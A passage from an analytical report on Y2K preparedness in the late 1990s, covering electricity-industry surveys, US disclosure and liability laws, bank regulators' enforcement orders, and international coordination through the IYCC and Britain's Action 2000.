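- claimed too many exceptions, or exceptions that put the grid at risk;
- missed two monthly reports in a row;
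- had no written plan, or did not report on its Y2K work to senior management.

NERC publicly named the companies that had finished. *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999) announced in August that more than 99 per cent of the critical parts of the American and Canadian systems were ready, and the accompanying report listed 251 organisations that met NERC's standard, some with limited exceptions. Fewer than 3 per cent of the critical components had any date fault, and most of those faults were nuisances such as a wrong date on a display. After the anonymous survey had let companies admit problems early on, the published list made it awkward for a company to be left off.

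### What the two laws changed

Congress dealt with the fear of lawsuits in two steps. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, Public Law 105-271, which Clinton signed on 19 October 1998, protected what firms said about Y2K. A person suing over a false or misleading Y2K statement now had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. If a utility warned others in good faith that a relay had failed its test and the relay turned out to be sound, the manufacturer would have had great difficulty winning a case.

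A firm could also label a written statement about its own systems or products a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". In most private lawsuits, the other side could not use the statement against the firm to prove that its contents were true. Federal agencies could mark a request for data as a special Y2K request, which kept the replies out of civil suits and exempted them from freedom-of-information requests. Until July 2001, the Act also exempted cooperation from the antitrust laws if its only purpose was to correct or avoid Y2K failures.

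The Act did not cover price fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, so utilities could share information about a slow supplier but could not agree to stop buying from it. It also did not protect statements in securities filings or sellers' advertising claims to consumers. Regulators could still enforce the law, and a company could still be liable if its product failed. The Act did not require anyone to disclose anything.

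David Swanson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represented investor-owned utilities, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works in February 1999 that the existing Act had helped but that fear of liability still had "a chilling effect" on some Y2K work. He asked Congress for another law to discourage unnecessary lawsuits. Congress passed the Y2K Act, Public Law 106-37, and Clinton signed it on 20 July 1999.

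This second law dealt with lawsuits over the failures themselves, except claims for personal injury or death. Before suing for damages, a customer had to send the supplier written notice and wait 30 days for an answer. If the supplier offered a repair, it got another 60 days to carry it out. In most cases a defendant had to pay only for its share of the fault. A software firm that was 10 per cent to blame for a loss of $1 million would owe $100,000, even if the customer could have collected the whole sum more easily from that firm than from the others at fault. The law also capped punitive damages against small businesses.

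One provision of the Act directly rewarded disclosure. Customers could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided by using information they had or should have had, including a supplier's published instructions for fixing its product. A supplier that published a repair therefore reduced what it might later owe. But the Act became law less than six months before the rollover and after the electricity industry's own deadline for being ready, so it can have done little to encourage power companies to share information during most of their repairs.

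### Did firms disclose more?

Electricity companies did share what they knew. The number of high-voltage organisations answering NERC's monthly survey rose from 144 in August 1998 to 155 in September, 188 in October and 191 in November. By the time of the January report, 2,821 of 2,888 distribution companies had also taken part. NERC wrote that information had flowed much more freely over the previous three months, and it credited the Disclosure Act and the credibility its first report had earned.

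The Act probably helped persuade some of the later firms to take part, but most had joined before it existed. In August, 144 organisations answered without any new legal protection, relying on NERC's promise of anonymity. The largest rise came in the month when Clinton signed the Act, but NERC had also published its first report in mid-September, so companies that had held back could see that it kept its promise. NERC and Swanson both spoke for companies that stood to gain from protection against lawsuits, so the participation figures are better evidence than their praise for the Act.

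The chemical industry provided much less information. At the same hearing as Swanson, Gerald Poje of the federal Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, said that nobody had enough data to judge the sector. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had surveyed its 192 members, which made perhaps 90 per cent of the country's chemicals, and 100 had replied. Many small firms that stored, repackaged or used dangerous chemicals did not belong to the association. Two large companies, Oxychem and Rohm and Haas, had given the Board detailed accounts of their Y2K work, but their methods did not suit a plant with 20 employees and no computer department.

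The week before the hearing, an accident at a firm in Allentown, Pennsylvania, with fewer than 20 employees killed five workers and damaged 11 other businesses. Poje did not link the accident to Y2K, but he used it to show that small plants could be as dangerous as large ones. The two main agencies responsible for such plants lacked the staff to check each one for Y2K problems and had no plans to do so. That November, Computerworld's *White House declares key infrastructure Y2K ready* reported that federal officials had high confidence in the critical sectors but still lacked solid information on small businesses and small chemical firms. The sector groups worked best where an association already reached almost every company.

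### Could anyone trust the answers?

The Senate Special Committee compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. It complained that industries had withheld the results of many surveys from the public and the committee. It also thought the data in NERC's first surveys did not support the summary's optimistic tone. In October 1998, 34 per cent of the companies had no written plan, only 13 per cent had contingency plans in place, and repairs and testing were on average 36 per cent complete.

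The committee had good reason to doubt the schedule. Average completion of repairs and testing rose from 28 per cent in August to 44 per cent in November, just over five percentage points a month. At that pace the work would have lasted until October 1999, more than four months past the deadline. But the work sped up. Utilities did much of their testing in spring and autumn, when demand for power was low and they could take equipment out of service. By 24 February 1999, when the committee published its doubts, Swanson was reporting that companies had tested nearly 60 per cent of their critical equipment.

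NERC relied on follow-up interviews rather than requiring outside checks of companies' answers, and it concluded that the reports were accurate or even too cautious. One utility had said that its written plan was still in progress, though the plan already filled a two-inch binder and staff used it every day. Others had counted systems that had nothing to do with keeping the power on. But many of these interviews were with companies that had reported a missing plan or a late finish, so they were good at finding companies that were doing better than they had said, but poor at finding ones that had wrongly reported that all was well. Anonymity removed a reason to lie, since customers would not see a company's answers, but it also prevented customers and neighbouring utilities from challenging careless ones.

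After the rollover, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) endorsed self-reporting, finding that national Y2K coordinators had almost always predicted results in their own countries better than outside organisations had. It argued that coordinators had good reason to be cautious because they would have to answer for the outcome, which outsiders overlooked when they dismissed the coordinators' statements as self-serving. It also noted that public reports were usually weeks or months out of date, which made outsiders too pessimistic when work was moving quickly.

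This finding is weaker than it sounds because serious disruption occurred almost nowhere, so anyone who had predicted a calm rollover was right, whether they knew the systems well or were simply optimistic. The IYCC had also worked for the coordinators, let them review its report in draft, and depended on them for its record of the outcome. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, noted that 32 countries reported no incidents on the IYCC's website, although reliable news services had described many incidents there. As with the federal agencies' own reports, large failures would have been hard to hide, so the record does support the coordinators' broad prediction that essential services would continue, but it is less useful for judging how accurately they reported smaller faults.

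Private groups had built databases that they did not share with outsiders, for reasons of liability, security or commercial secrecy. According to the IYCC, test results for a particular medical device helped people with access decide what to work on, but confidential ratings of whole organisations, such as airports, were usually no better than public information, and sometimes worse.

### Checking the sectors they depended on

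A power company could finish all its own repairs and still lose the telephone lines that carried readings from its substations. Swanson said that without these readings a utility would be "flying blind". Power companies owned most of their communications equipment, but much of their traffic ran over outside networks.

Electricity and telephone companies could not all test their systems together. North America had about 3,200 electricity organisations and more than 1,400 telephone companies, and a single large utility might use 40 or 50 telephone companies. Telephone companies could not lend live circuits to every customer for testing, just as power companies could not run a joint test with every factory. The two industries instead planned a few demonstration tests whose results everyone could use, and arranged to coordinate their contingency plans at a meeting in January 1999. NERC also advised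 companies to have backup voice systems that would not fail from the same cause as the main ones.

The electricity industry scheduled two drills for 1999. In the first, on 8 and 9 April, utilities would send staff to substations to read the meters and report by backup radio or satellite telephone. The drill would not change how the grid ran. The second, on 8 and 9 September, would be a dress rehearsal for New Year's Eve, coordinated with the gas and telephone industries.

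PJM Interconnection, which ran a regional grid in the eastern United States, had already held a smaller drill in December 1998. Its operators pretended to have lost their normal voice lines and their voice and data links with another company. They had to use satellite telephones, which let only one person speak at a time, to collect the figures needed to check whether power flowing between the two systems matched the schedule. The operators ran into mundane problems. Some did not know which screen showed the figures, and they needed clearer rules on how often to report. They also had to name the two points between which power was flowing, because a plus or minus sign left the direction unclear. PJM began writing a procedure for these calls.

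Customers could also endanger the grid. Some chemical plants, unsure whether the power would stay on, considered shutting down over the rollover for safety. Utilities planned to run extra generators in case some failed, on a holiday weekend when demand would already be reduced. If large plants also shut down without warning, generation could exceed demand and raise voltage and frequency to dangerous levels. The shutdowns could then help cause the power failure the plants feared, so Poje and Swanson both urged chemical companies to tell their utilities in advance what they intended to do.

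## Where could regulators compel repairs?

Federal agencies could examine any bank whose deposits the government insured, order it to change its practices, and fine it if it disobeyed. A bank's directors therefore could not choose whether to check its computers for date faults or whether to tell anyone the result, while the owner of a small chemical plant could.

Five agencies shared this job. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, the Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings associations, and the National Credit Union Administration supervised credit unions. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divided supervision of state-chartered banks. All five coordinated their policies through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC).

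### From advice to binding standards

The regulators started with advice, issuing eight guidance papers between June 1996 and May 1998 on subjects such as project management, testing, contingency plans and the suppliers and customers a bank depended on. They could already punish a bank that did nothing, because the law let them stop any unsafe practice. In November 1997 the Federal Reserve (1997) announced its first enforcement action over Y2K, a cease-and-desist order against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation of Eatonton, Georgia. The company had $209 million in assets and owned three banks, according to American Banker's *Government Gets Tough with Bank on Year 2000*. The FDIC and the state issued similar orders against the banks.

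On 15 October 1998 every agency except the credit union regulator adopted a common set of standards. The standards took effect that day, and the agencies invited comments only afterwards because so little time remained. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq (1999), the "should's" of the earlier papers had become "shall's", meaning that recommendations had become requirements.

The OCC's *Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1998) required each bank to list the critical systems that were not ready, write a project plan and test the repairs. Someone independent, such as an auditor, had to help check the test results. The bank also needed a plan for staying open if a critical system failed. If its repairs were running late, it needed a second plan with dates for switching to an alternative, such as another supplier. It had to find out which large customers might be at risk, since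 a borrower whose own computers failed might not be able to repay a loan. Managers had to report to the directors in writing at least every quarter.

The standards also set dates for testing:

- 31 December 1998: substantially complete the testing of systems the bank controlled itself.
- 1 January 1999: begin testing systems that outside suppliers controlled.
- 31 March 1999: substantially complete those tests, and begin testing with other important partners, such as payment networks.
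- 30 June 1999: finish testing all critical systems.

The last date left six months to deal with whatever the tests turned up.

If a bank fell short, its regulator could demand a plan to correct the problem, normally within 30 days, and then had 30 days to respond. If the bank failed to produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the regulator could order it to correct the problem. The regulator could ask a federal court to enforce that order without first holding its own hearing, and could fine a bank that disobeyed.

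The agencies issued the Y2K standards as guidelines rather than regulations so that they could respond differently to a small delay and a serious failure. Under the banking law they used, a regulator had to demand a plan from any bank that broke a regulation, but could choose whether to demand one from a bank that fell short of a guideline.

The standards probably changed little for banks already following the advice. A bank did not have to write a new plan if its regulator had accepted the old one, and the agencies estimated the extra paperwork at 20 to 68 hours a year for each institution. Mainly, the standards gave regulators a faster way to deal with banks that lagged.

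### Examining every bank

Examiners visited the banks instead of relying on questionnaires. By the end of March 1999, they had finished a second round of visits to the institutions the FDIC supervised. *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector* (Tanoue, 1999), which the FDIC's chairman presented to a House committee, gives the ratings for all 10,379 insured banks and savings associations that the agencies had assessed: 10,042 were "Satisfactory", 313 "Needs Improvement" and 24 "Unsatisfactory".

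A bank rated satisfactory was on or close to its own schedule, and its managers could easily correct any weaknesses. A bank rated as needing improvement might be late with its tests or short of money or staff. At a bank rated unsatisfactory, the project was seriously behind and the directors did not understand what the date change could do to the bank. From April, FDIC examiners would phone or visit each satisfactory bank at least every 90 days. They would visit the others at least that often and phone them within 45 days of each visit.

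Regulators seldom used their strongest powers. By 31 March 1999 the FDIC had completed 552 corrective actions against banks. In 379 of these, the bank's directors passed a resolution promising to fix the problem, and in another 141 the bank signed a memorandum of understanding. The FDIC asked 22 banks for formal plans and issued only ten cease-and-desist orders. In *Testimony of John D. Hawke, Jr* (1999), the head of the OCC described a similar pattern among national banks. The OCC had issued or agreed to 353 supervisory directives, its most common measure, but only two consent orders and one order under its new fast procedure. It had also begun that procedure against 53 banks.

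Tanoue cited as evidence that the measures worked the fact that 488 of the 552 banks had since reached a satisfactory rating. Some of them would probably have caught up anyway. Among national banks, the share that had finished testing all their own critical systems rose from about 75 per cent at the end of December to 95 per cent three months later, and many of the late finishers had found testing slower than they expected. The regulators examined every bank, so there was no unexamined group for comparison. But examiners found the weak banks early enough to press them, which nobody could do for chemical plants that had not answered a survey.

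The FDIC became stricter as 2000 approached. In April 1999 it told its regional offices that they should generally seek a formal plan or a cease-and-desist order for any bank rated below satisfactory. It also prepared standard wording so that the offices could act quickly.

The agencies also checked their own examiners. The OCC kept a database of examiners' answers to set questions and looked for banks whose ratings did not fit those answers. If a bank had missed a deadline but still had a satisfactory rating, the office that supervised it had to follow up. A separate team of experienced staff reviewed samples of the examiners' work. The FDIC's inspector general judged the agency's programme effective overall but found some exceptions in the examinations he reviewed. The FDIC tightened its instructions in response.

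### The order against Zia New Mexico Bank

Zia New Mexico Bank, in Tucumcari, had only about $16 million in assets. On 14 December 1998 the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order that dealt entirely with its Y2K work. The bank's directors had agreed to the order a week earlier and given up their right to a hearing. The text, in the Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of Zia New Mexico Bank* (1998), set a timetable that ran from the date of the order:

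- Within 10 days, the bank had to set aside money and staff and appoint a senior manager, acceptable to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, to run the work.
- Within 30 days, it had to submit plans for repairing and testing all its critical systems, and a programme for preparing to operate without them.
- Within 45 days, it had to assess the customers who could cause it serious losses and submit a plan for what it would do if repairs were not finished in time.
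- Within 60 days, it had to work out how the failure of each critical system would affect its main business.

The directors had to meet at least every two weeks to review progress, and they had to send the minutes to Dallas within five days. The bank had to send a written report every month and could not change an approved plan without permission.

The repair and test plans were due on 13 January 1999, two weeks after the standards' deadline for banks to substantially complete testing of their own systems. The order therefore could not put Zia back on the original schedule, but it set a new one and required the bank's directors to account for it every two weeks.

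Nobody found out whether this would have been enough, because state regulators closed the bank on a Friday in April 1999. Its two branches reopened the following Monday as part of another bank. American Banker's *Capital Briefs* reported that William Verant, who headed New Mexico's financial regulator, blamed the lack of capital and not Y2K. The bank had been under a separate order since June 1997, and in February 1999 the Federal Reserve (1999) determined that it had been significantly short of capital since at least 30 October 1998, six weeks before the Y2K order.

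Regulators could have used the same procedure for a bank that could not repair its computers, though Hawke called it a last resort. Tanoue warned that it might be harder in such a case. The FDIC normally has fairly good records when it closes a bank, but a date fault might corrupt them, and staff would then have to reconstruct the accounts before moving deposits elsewhere. The FDIC was therefore considering whether to require some high-risk banks to keep a standard backup of their accounts.

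### One processor, more than 200 banks

A bank could repair all its own computers and still be unable to serve its customers. Nearly every bank relied on outside companies for at least some of its data processing, and a date fault at one of these companies could disrupt all its client banks on the same day. A small bank had little hope of inspecting a large processing company or getting it to speed up its repairs.

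By the end of March 1999, bank regulators had assessed 256 service providers and software vendors, rating 249 satisfactory and seven in need of improvement. They passed each company's results to the banks that used it, so one examination could inform hundreds of banks. They contacted every provider again each quarter, whatever its rating.

First Data Corporation, a large processor of card payments, was one of the companies that fell behind. The problem was in a single system, Envoy, at its data centre in Nashville. First Data said that Envoy accounted for about 2 per cent of its Y2K work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Agencies, First Data Agree on Y2K Readiness Deadlines* (1999), but the system served more than 200 banks, savings associations and credit unions.

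On 29 March 1999 the five regulators and First Data signed an agreement, which appears in the FDIC's *In the Matter of First Data Corporation, Atlanta, Georgia* (1999). First Data had to finish testing Envoy by 30 June and have the repaired system in full use by 11 July. It had to send the regulators a report every two weeks and its client banks an update every month. First Data could not sign up any new bank to use Envoy until the system was ready.

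If First Data missed the July date, it would have to tell every client bank in writing. Any bank could then leave without paying a termination fee, and First Data would have to help transfer that bank's records to a competitor. The regulators thus let banks leave when their contracts might not have allowed it, and gave First Data a commercial reason to finish on time.

This threat would have been difficult to carry out. More than 200 institutions might have sought another processor with less than six months left, and their new processors would have had to take them on while finishing their own preparations. The OCC was already studying how much extra work the satisfactory providers could handle. If the deadline had been much later than July, the banks would have had the right to leave but no other processor able to take them.

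First Data complied, and the regulators ended the agreement on 25 August 1999, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Financial Regulators Lift Year 2000 Agreement With First Data* (1999). The next day the agencies announced a similar agreement with Global Payment Systems, also in Atlanta, which they did not lift until 1 December, according to the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Enforcement Actions* (1999) shows that Premier Data Corporation was under a Y2K provision from February until 6 December, less than four weeks before the rollover.

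The regulators' power over processors let them address a shared weakness at its source. In March 2000, FFIEC (2000) listed better oversight of service providers, software vendors and consultants among ten characteristics of the best-prepared institutions.

### What the 99.7 per cent measured

The share of institutions with a satisfactory rating rose through 1999. It was just under 97 per cent for banks and savings associations in March. With credit unions included, it was 99 per cent at the end of June, according to FFIEC's *Regulators Report That 99% of All Federally Insured Financial Institutions are Prepared* (1999), and 99.7 per cent in mid-September. Hawke stressed that the regulators had not simply relied on what the banks told them. OCC's *Federal Regulators Report to Nation on Y2K Progress* (1999) records that examiners had visited each institution at least twice. These visits made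 the ratings stronger evidence than the federal agencies' reports on themselves or the electricity industry's survey.

The figure gave the share of institutions with the top rating, which depended partly on examiners' judgement, not the share that had met every deadline. Hawke testified in April that about 96 per cent of national banks were rated satisfactory, the top rating, at the end of March, but that about 25 per cent had missed that month's target for testing with outside providers. At least about 21 per cent of national banks had therefore missed the target and still held the top rating. Part of this gap arose because examiners rarely visited on the last day of a quarter.

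This also explains why regulators appeared to disagree with Weiss Ratings, a private firm whose survey suggested that about a third of the banks and savings associations that replied had missed a deadline. Hawke objected that such firms worked from limited information and could mislead customers. But both could be right, because Weiss was counting missed deadlines while the regulators were judging whether a bank would be ready in time.

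By September the gap had probably narrowed. Hawke had told examiners that a national bank that missed the June deadline should normally lose its satisfactory rating. He allowed exceptions for banks that would finish within two weeks, or that would soon finish an insignificant remaining share of their critical systems. At the September announcement he reported more than ratings, saying that 99.7 per cent of institutions had finished their repairs and tests.

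The percentage also gave every institution the same weight, so a bank the size of Zia counted as much as one with branches across the country. In March, examiners had rated 97 or 98 per cent of the smaller national banks satisfactory, but only 88 per cent of those with more than $1 billion in assets. The OCC kept teams of examiners in the largest banks because their systems were complicated. If one of the few institutions still behind in September had been very large, the risk would have been serious despite the 99.7 per cent figure. On 1 January 2000 the regulators reported no significant disruptions, according to the Federal Reserve's *Insured Financial Institutions Operating Normally Following Century Date Change* (2000).

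### Brokers, reactors and medical devices

Other federal regulators also had legal powers but used them mainly to get information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets and the firms that trade in them. After Senator Bennett introduced a bill on Y2K disclosure, the SEC reminded public companies, investment firms and local governments that issued bonds that the ban on misleading investors also applied to Y2K. In guidance issued in August 1998, it asked companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans.

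A company could meet this duty without repairing anything, as long as it told investors that it was behind. The SEC was relying on investors to react to bad news, and on managers to start repairs before they had to publish it. It had more direct control over broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the SEC took action against broker-dealers that failed to report on their readiness. It could prove that a firm had not reported without testing the firm's computers.

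The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had far greater powers over nuclear plants, since no one could run a reactor without its licence. In May 1998 it sent Generic Letter 98-01 to the operators of working power reactors, requiring each to state in writing within 90 days whether it had a suitable Y2K programme. By 1 July 1999 each operator had to confirm that its plant was ready or would be ready in time, and give a schedule for any unfinished work. But the Commission did not prescribe repairs in the letter, and the details of the repairs came from guidance the industry had written.

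This demand was much lighter than the bank standards, but operators had good reason to take it seriously. Their licences already required safety systems to work, so an operator whose reactor had a dangerous date fault would have been in breach even without a letter about Y2K. The Commission could start with a simple question because it had the power to inspect a plant whose answer looked doubtful and, if necessary, shut it down.

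The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ran a website that listed devices and linked to manufacturers' statements about Y2K. This saved thousands of hospitals from writing separately to the same manufacturers. But the information was only as accurate as the manufacturers' reports, and because chips varied within a model, a hospital's pump might not be ready even if the manufacturer had reported that the model was. The FDA regulated the manufacturers, but hospitals had to locate their own pumps and decide which to replace.

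### Where compulsion ran out

The Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that there had been too little time for top-down federal regulation, except in industries that were already highly regulated, such as finance. It cited small chemical producers as an example of an industry that was not highly regulated. It added that most information about readiness was out of date as soon as it was published.

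Chemical plants were regulated, but the agencies responsible for their safety had too few inspectors. The Chemical Safety Board could investigate accidents and recommend changes but could not issue orders or fines.

| Sector | What regulators could inspect | What they could order | What they could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Every insured bank and the main companies that processed banks' data | Repairs, tests, plans and deadlines | Disobeying an order, with fines |
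| Securities | Broker-dealers directly; other public companies mostly through their published statements | Reports and disclosures | Missing reports and misleading statements |
| Nuclear power | Every reactor | Written answers, repairs or a shutdown | Breaking licence conditions or safety rules |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers, but not every device in a hospital | Corrections or recalls of dangerous devices | Breaking device law |
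| Small chemical plants | Individual plants, but too few inspectors to visit them all | Compliance with existing safety rules | Breaking those rules |

The banks' experience supports much of the committee's claim. The October 1998 standards were based on a law Congress had passed in 1991, and the agencies had adopted general standards for banks' information systems in 1995. The agencies already had trained examiners and a list of every bank. Even so, they issued the Y2K standards only 11 weeks before the first testing deadline. An agency that began in 1998 without inspectors or a full list of plants could hardly have caught up.

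Legal authority was easier to create than a staff of inspectors. In 1998 Congress passed the Examination Parity and Year 2000 Readiness for Financial Institutions Act to ensure that financial regulators had enough power to examine for Y2K readiness. A year later, the agencies cited the act as part of the legal basis for the First Data agreement. A new law could therefore take effect in time if an agency already had the staff to use it.

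The government was also partly to blame for the shortage of time. Bank regulators had issued their first guidance paper in June 1996, and Moynihan had warned Clinton that July. Three and a half years might have been enough to train some inspectors and visit the most dangerous plants. The committee, which started work in April 1998, was describing what was practical by then. It was also defending its own approach. Bennett had introduced the Senate bill that led to the Disclosure Act of 1998, and his vice-chairman, Christopher Dodd, had helped pass the Y2K Act of 1999, which was meant to discourage needless lawsuits.

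The committee's argument that information goes out of date is a weaker one against regulation. A rating could be outdated within weeks, but bank examiners dealt with this by checking again every quarter. Sectors that relied on occasional voluntary surveys also had outdated information, and they had fewer ways to correct it.

Not every sector needed compulsion. In August 1999 the electricity industry reported that it was ready, although the Department of Energy had no authority to order repairs. The industry's association reached nearly every company, and each company knew that a neighbour's failure could bring down its own system. Small chemical firms had no examiners like those for banks and no association that reached most of them, so both regulation and the voluntary approach were weakest among these firms.

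A demand for information might still have helped there. The safety agencies could not inspect every small plant. But with the legal power to require an answer, they could have sent each plant they knew of a short letter like the nuclear regulator's, asking whether it had checked its safety controls and could shut down by hand. They could then have sent their few inspectors to plants that did not reply or gave worrying answers. They would still have missed any firm not on their lists and left most of the reassuring answers unchecked.

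## How did governments coordinate across borders?

Banks, airlines, telephone companies and weather services exchanged data across borders, so a country that had finished its repairs could still suffer from its neighbours' failures. But American regulators could not order a foreign bank to test its computers, and no international body could order a government to make repairs. Governments therefore had to rely on persuasion, money and shared information, much as Koskinen did with private firms in the United States.

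### From seminars to the United Nations

In 1997 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, began an outreach campaign on Y2K through infoDev, its programme supporting information technology in those countries. In August 1998 the OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries, reported that the Bank was doing more than anyone else for countries outside the OECD, where awareness was still low. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the Bank held seminars for senior officials from June to October 1998. It also offered a tool kit for managing the work and grants for planning and carrying it out.

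Britain made the first and largest contribution to the infoDev programme, £10 million, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), a report to Parliament on the lessons of Y2K. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) later calculated that developed countries had given more than $100 million in direct Y2K aid and that the World Bank had lent another $169 million. Together, this was little more than 0.1% of the $200 billion that the IYCC estimated private organisations spent worldwide. The aid could pay for a national Y2K office and some critical government repairs, but companies had to pay for their own repairs.

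In June 1998 the United Nations passed a resolution encouraging countries to cooperate. That December, the UN and the World Bank brought national Y2K representatives together in New York. About 120 countries sent delegates, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there", as Koskinen later told a House subcommittee. The delegates still agreed they needed a body to connect the separate efforts, and the IYCC opened two months later.

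More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second UN meeting, in June 1999. The Senate Special Committee found that nearly all of them had mounted a serious national effort by then. This was a broad judgement, because the committee also said it was hard to get accurate information about how much other countries depended on computers and how far their repairs had progressed. But a government with a coordinator and a programme under way was in a much better position than one whose delegate did not know the purpose of the meeting.

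### A centre with no power to command

The IYCC was a small office in Washington, directed by Bruce McConnell. A UN working group on informatics gave it official backing, the World Bank paid for it, and several governments provided help in kind. The World Information Technology and Services Alliance, an industry body, also assisted. The IYCC never formally belonged to the UN or the Bank.

This arrangement let McConnell's staff approach a government's official Y2K coordinator with the UN's backing, without waiting for UN committees to approve each step. The British government thought the IYCC was allowed to ignore the usual procedures because nobody expected it to set a precedent, and also credited the Americans with putting senior people in place quickly.

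The IYCC could not order repairs, inspect a power station or punish a government for a false report, so its staff depended on finding people who wanted to help. Towards the end of 1999, those working on Y2K internationally adopted a practice of "pushing on any open door", which meant asking an institution for help once and going elsewhere if it showed little interest. They still needed formal channels when somebody had to approve spending, and some institutions moved too slowly to be useful.

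The IYCC sent an electronic bulletin about every ten days to more than 400 correspondents in over 170 countries. Its website had more than 3,000 pages and received over 9 million hits, though one reader could account for many of them. The IYCC also counted 45 conferences in eight regions among its work. At these meetings, neighbouring countries could identify the power lines, telephone links and transport routes they shared. The British government thought that regional cooperation, particularly in East Africa, southern Africa and South America, had weakened the belief that Y2K was a Western problem for the West to fix.

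British organizations also helped other countries more directly. NHS Estates, part of Britain's public health service, sent teams to 13 countries to check their health sectors and advised national coordinators through the IYCC's web link. Britain's Meteorological Office provided over £1 million to replace faulty weather equipment abroad, since forecasters everywhere use each other's observations. British Telecommunications, which had started its repairs early, told foreign telephone companies what it had found. It also chaired the International Telecommunication Union's Y2K task force, which helped manufacturers tell users what telephone switches had the fault.

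Good information could also calm unnecessary fears. Before the rollover, some people worried that Russian gas supplies would fail. Finland's gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia, publicly dismissed the concern and turned out to be right. The IYCC cited the case to support its trust in self-reporting.

For the rollover, the IYCC recruited 159 countries to report their condition in a standard form on its website. According to KnowNet's *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, the watch was to begin in New Zealand, 13 hours ahead of Greenwich Mean Time, so that countries further west could learn from any failures there. The IYCC arranged for the G8 group of large economies, other donors, the UN's emergency coordinator, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help any country that could not cope alone. In early January 2000, it reduced its monitoring but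 kept this help on standby, according to USINFO (2000).

The Senate committee thought the IYCC had probably helped countries catch up, especially those that had started slowly. The British government praised it even more warmly, but Britain had sat on its steering committee from the start and had contributed to the World Bank fund that paid for it. Multinational companies also worked on their own plants and pushed the countries where they operated to prepare, and the Senate committee believed that forecasters had underestimated the companies' influence. Nearly every country took part in the IYCC's network, so there is no comparable group from which to judge what would have happened without it.

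### Banks and airlines

Finance and aviation each had their own international arrangement, pairing an official body with a private one. In finance, national regulators worked through the Joint Year 2000 Council, and financial institutions worked through a group called Global 2000.

A payment from London to New York passes through computers that different countries supervise. British regulators could press the sending bank to fix its systems but had no power over the receiving bank. The two banks could test the payment together, but neither could make a reluctant third bank join in. The IYCC credited the success of the partnership between regulators and banks to the regulators' authority and the banks' resources, and said the partnership had "set the tone" for other sectors. Banks had a strong commercial reason to test with their foreign partners anyway, so it is hard to say how much the partnership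 added.

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose members are governments, worked with the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. A safe flight depends on the airline's own systems, the airports at both ends and the air traffic control centres along the route. An airline could check its aircraft, but it needed governments to find out about much of the rest.

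ICAO collected detailed information on airports, air traffic control and airlines in each country, but did not make the website with this information public until December 1999. The British government praised the technical work of ICAO and IATA but blamed the delay for allowing stories about planes falling from the sky to continue. Earlier publication would have supported the reassuring advice IATA was already giving. The IYCC credited the two bodies with "a glitch-free date change", which was slightly too generous, since an American aviation weather system sent out data with the wrong year.

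The European Union was late to coordinate, though it might have been expected to lead on cross-border services. Some of its departments did useful work, such as helping nuclear power plants in eastern Europe, but it had no high-level group for questions involving several departments until after a summit in Cologne in June 1999.

### The British programme

Britain was unusually thorough in checking the services that the rest of the country depended on. In March 1998 the Cabinet Office hired the consultants Ernst & Young to map them. The firm identified 58 main processes, with more than 1,000 smaller ones beneath them, and traced how a failure in one could affect the others. Criminal justice in England and Wales, for example, depended on seven separate organisations.

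The government gave the job of using this map to Action 2000, a company it had created and funded with £58 million. Action 2000 had started as a campaign to warn small businesses about Y2K. It was set apart from the government so that businesses would trust it, and its chairman, Don Cruickshank, was a former regulator with a background in commerce. Under what became the National Infrastructure Programme, Action 2000 divided essential services into 25 sectors and took three steps in each:

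1. It appointed a Responsible Body, such as a regulator, to oversee the sector's assessment.
2. The Responsible Body commissioned someone independent of the service providers to judge whether they were ready.
3. Action 2000 published the results at meetings of the National Infrastructure Forum, which brought the providers together, and from April 1999 in newspaper advertisements.

The Responsible Body for water and sewerage was Ofwat, the industry's regulator. It commissioned three studies from independent engineers, who sent questionnaires, visited sites, read documents, questioned operating staff and watched tests. They also examined contingency plans and suppliers. Action 2000 reported results with a "traffic light" system in which blue, the best colour, meant that assessors had found no risk of material disruption. The whole water industry was amber in October 1998 and blue by June 1999.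 Ofwat checked again in September and December.

Action 2000 had no legal power to order repairs, but it told companies it would publish results for individual organisations and name those that fell short. According to the British government, no organisation wanted to be the only one in its sector publicly known to be behind. Companies also had a commercial reason to take part, because they could learn whether the services they relied on would work.

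In the United States, by contrast, most sectors relied on companies to report on themselves, and the public never saw many of the results. American bank examinations were closer to the British approach because outsiders checked each institution, but the examiners could also issue orders.

| | British programme | American electricity survey | American bank examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged readiness | Independent assessors | The companies themselves | Government examiners |
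| What the public learned | Colour ratings by sector, with the threat of naming organisations that lagged | Combined results, later a list of companies that were ready | Combined ratings and formal orders |
| Pressure on those behind | Publicity, and regulators in some sectors | Closer supervision by the industry's own council | Orders and fines |

The British government called its assessment "probably the most rigorous anywhere in the world". It was praising its own programme, but the assessment did have an advantage over the American surveys. An engineer who watches a test can discover that a system is not ready when its manager believes it is, whereas a questionnaire would only record the manager's mistaken belief.

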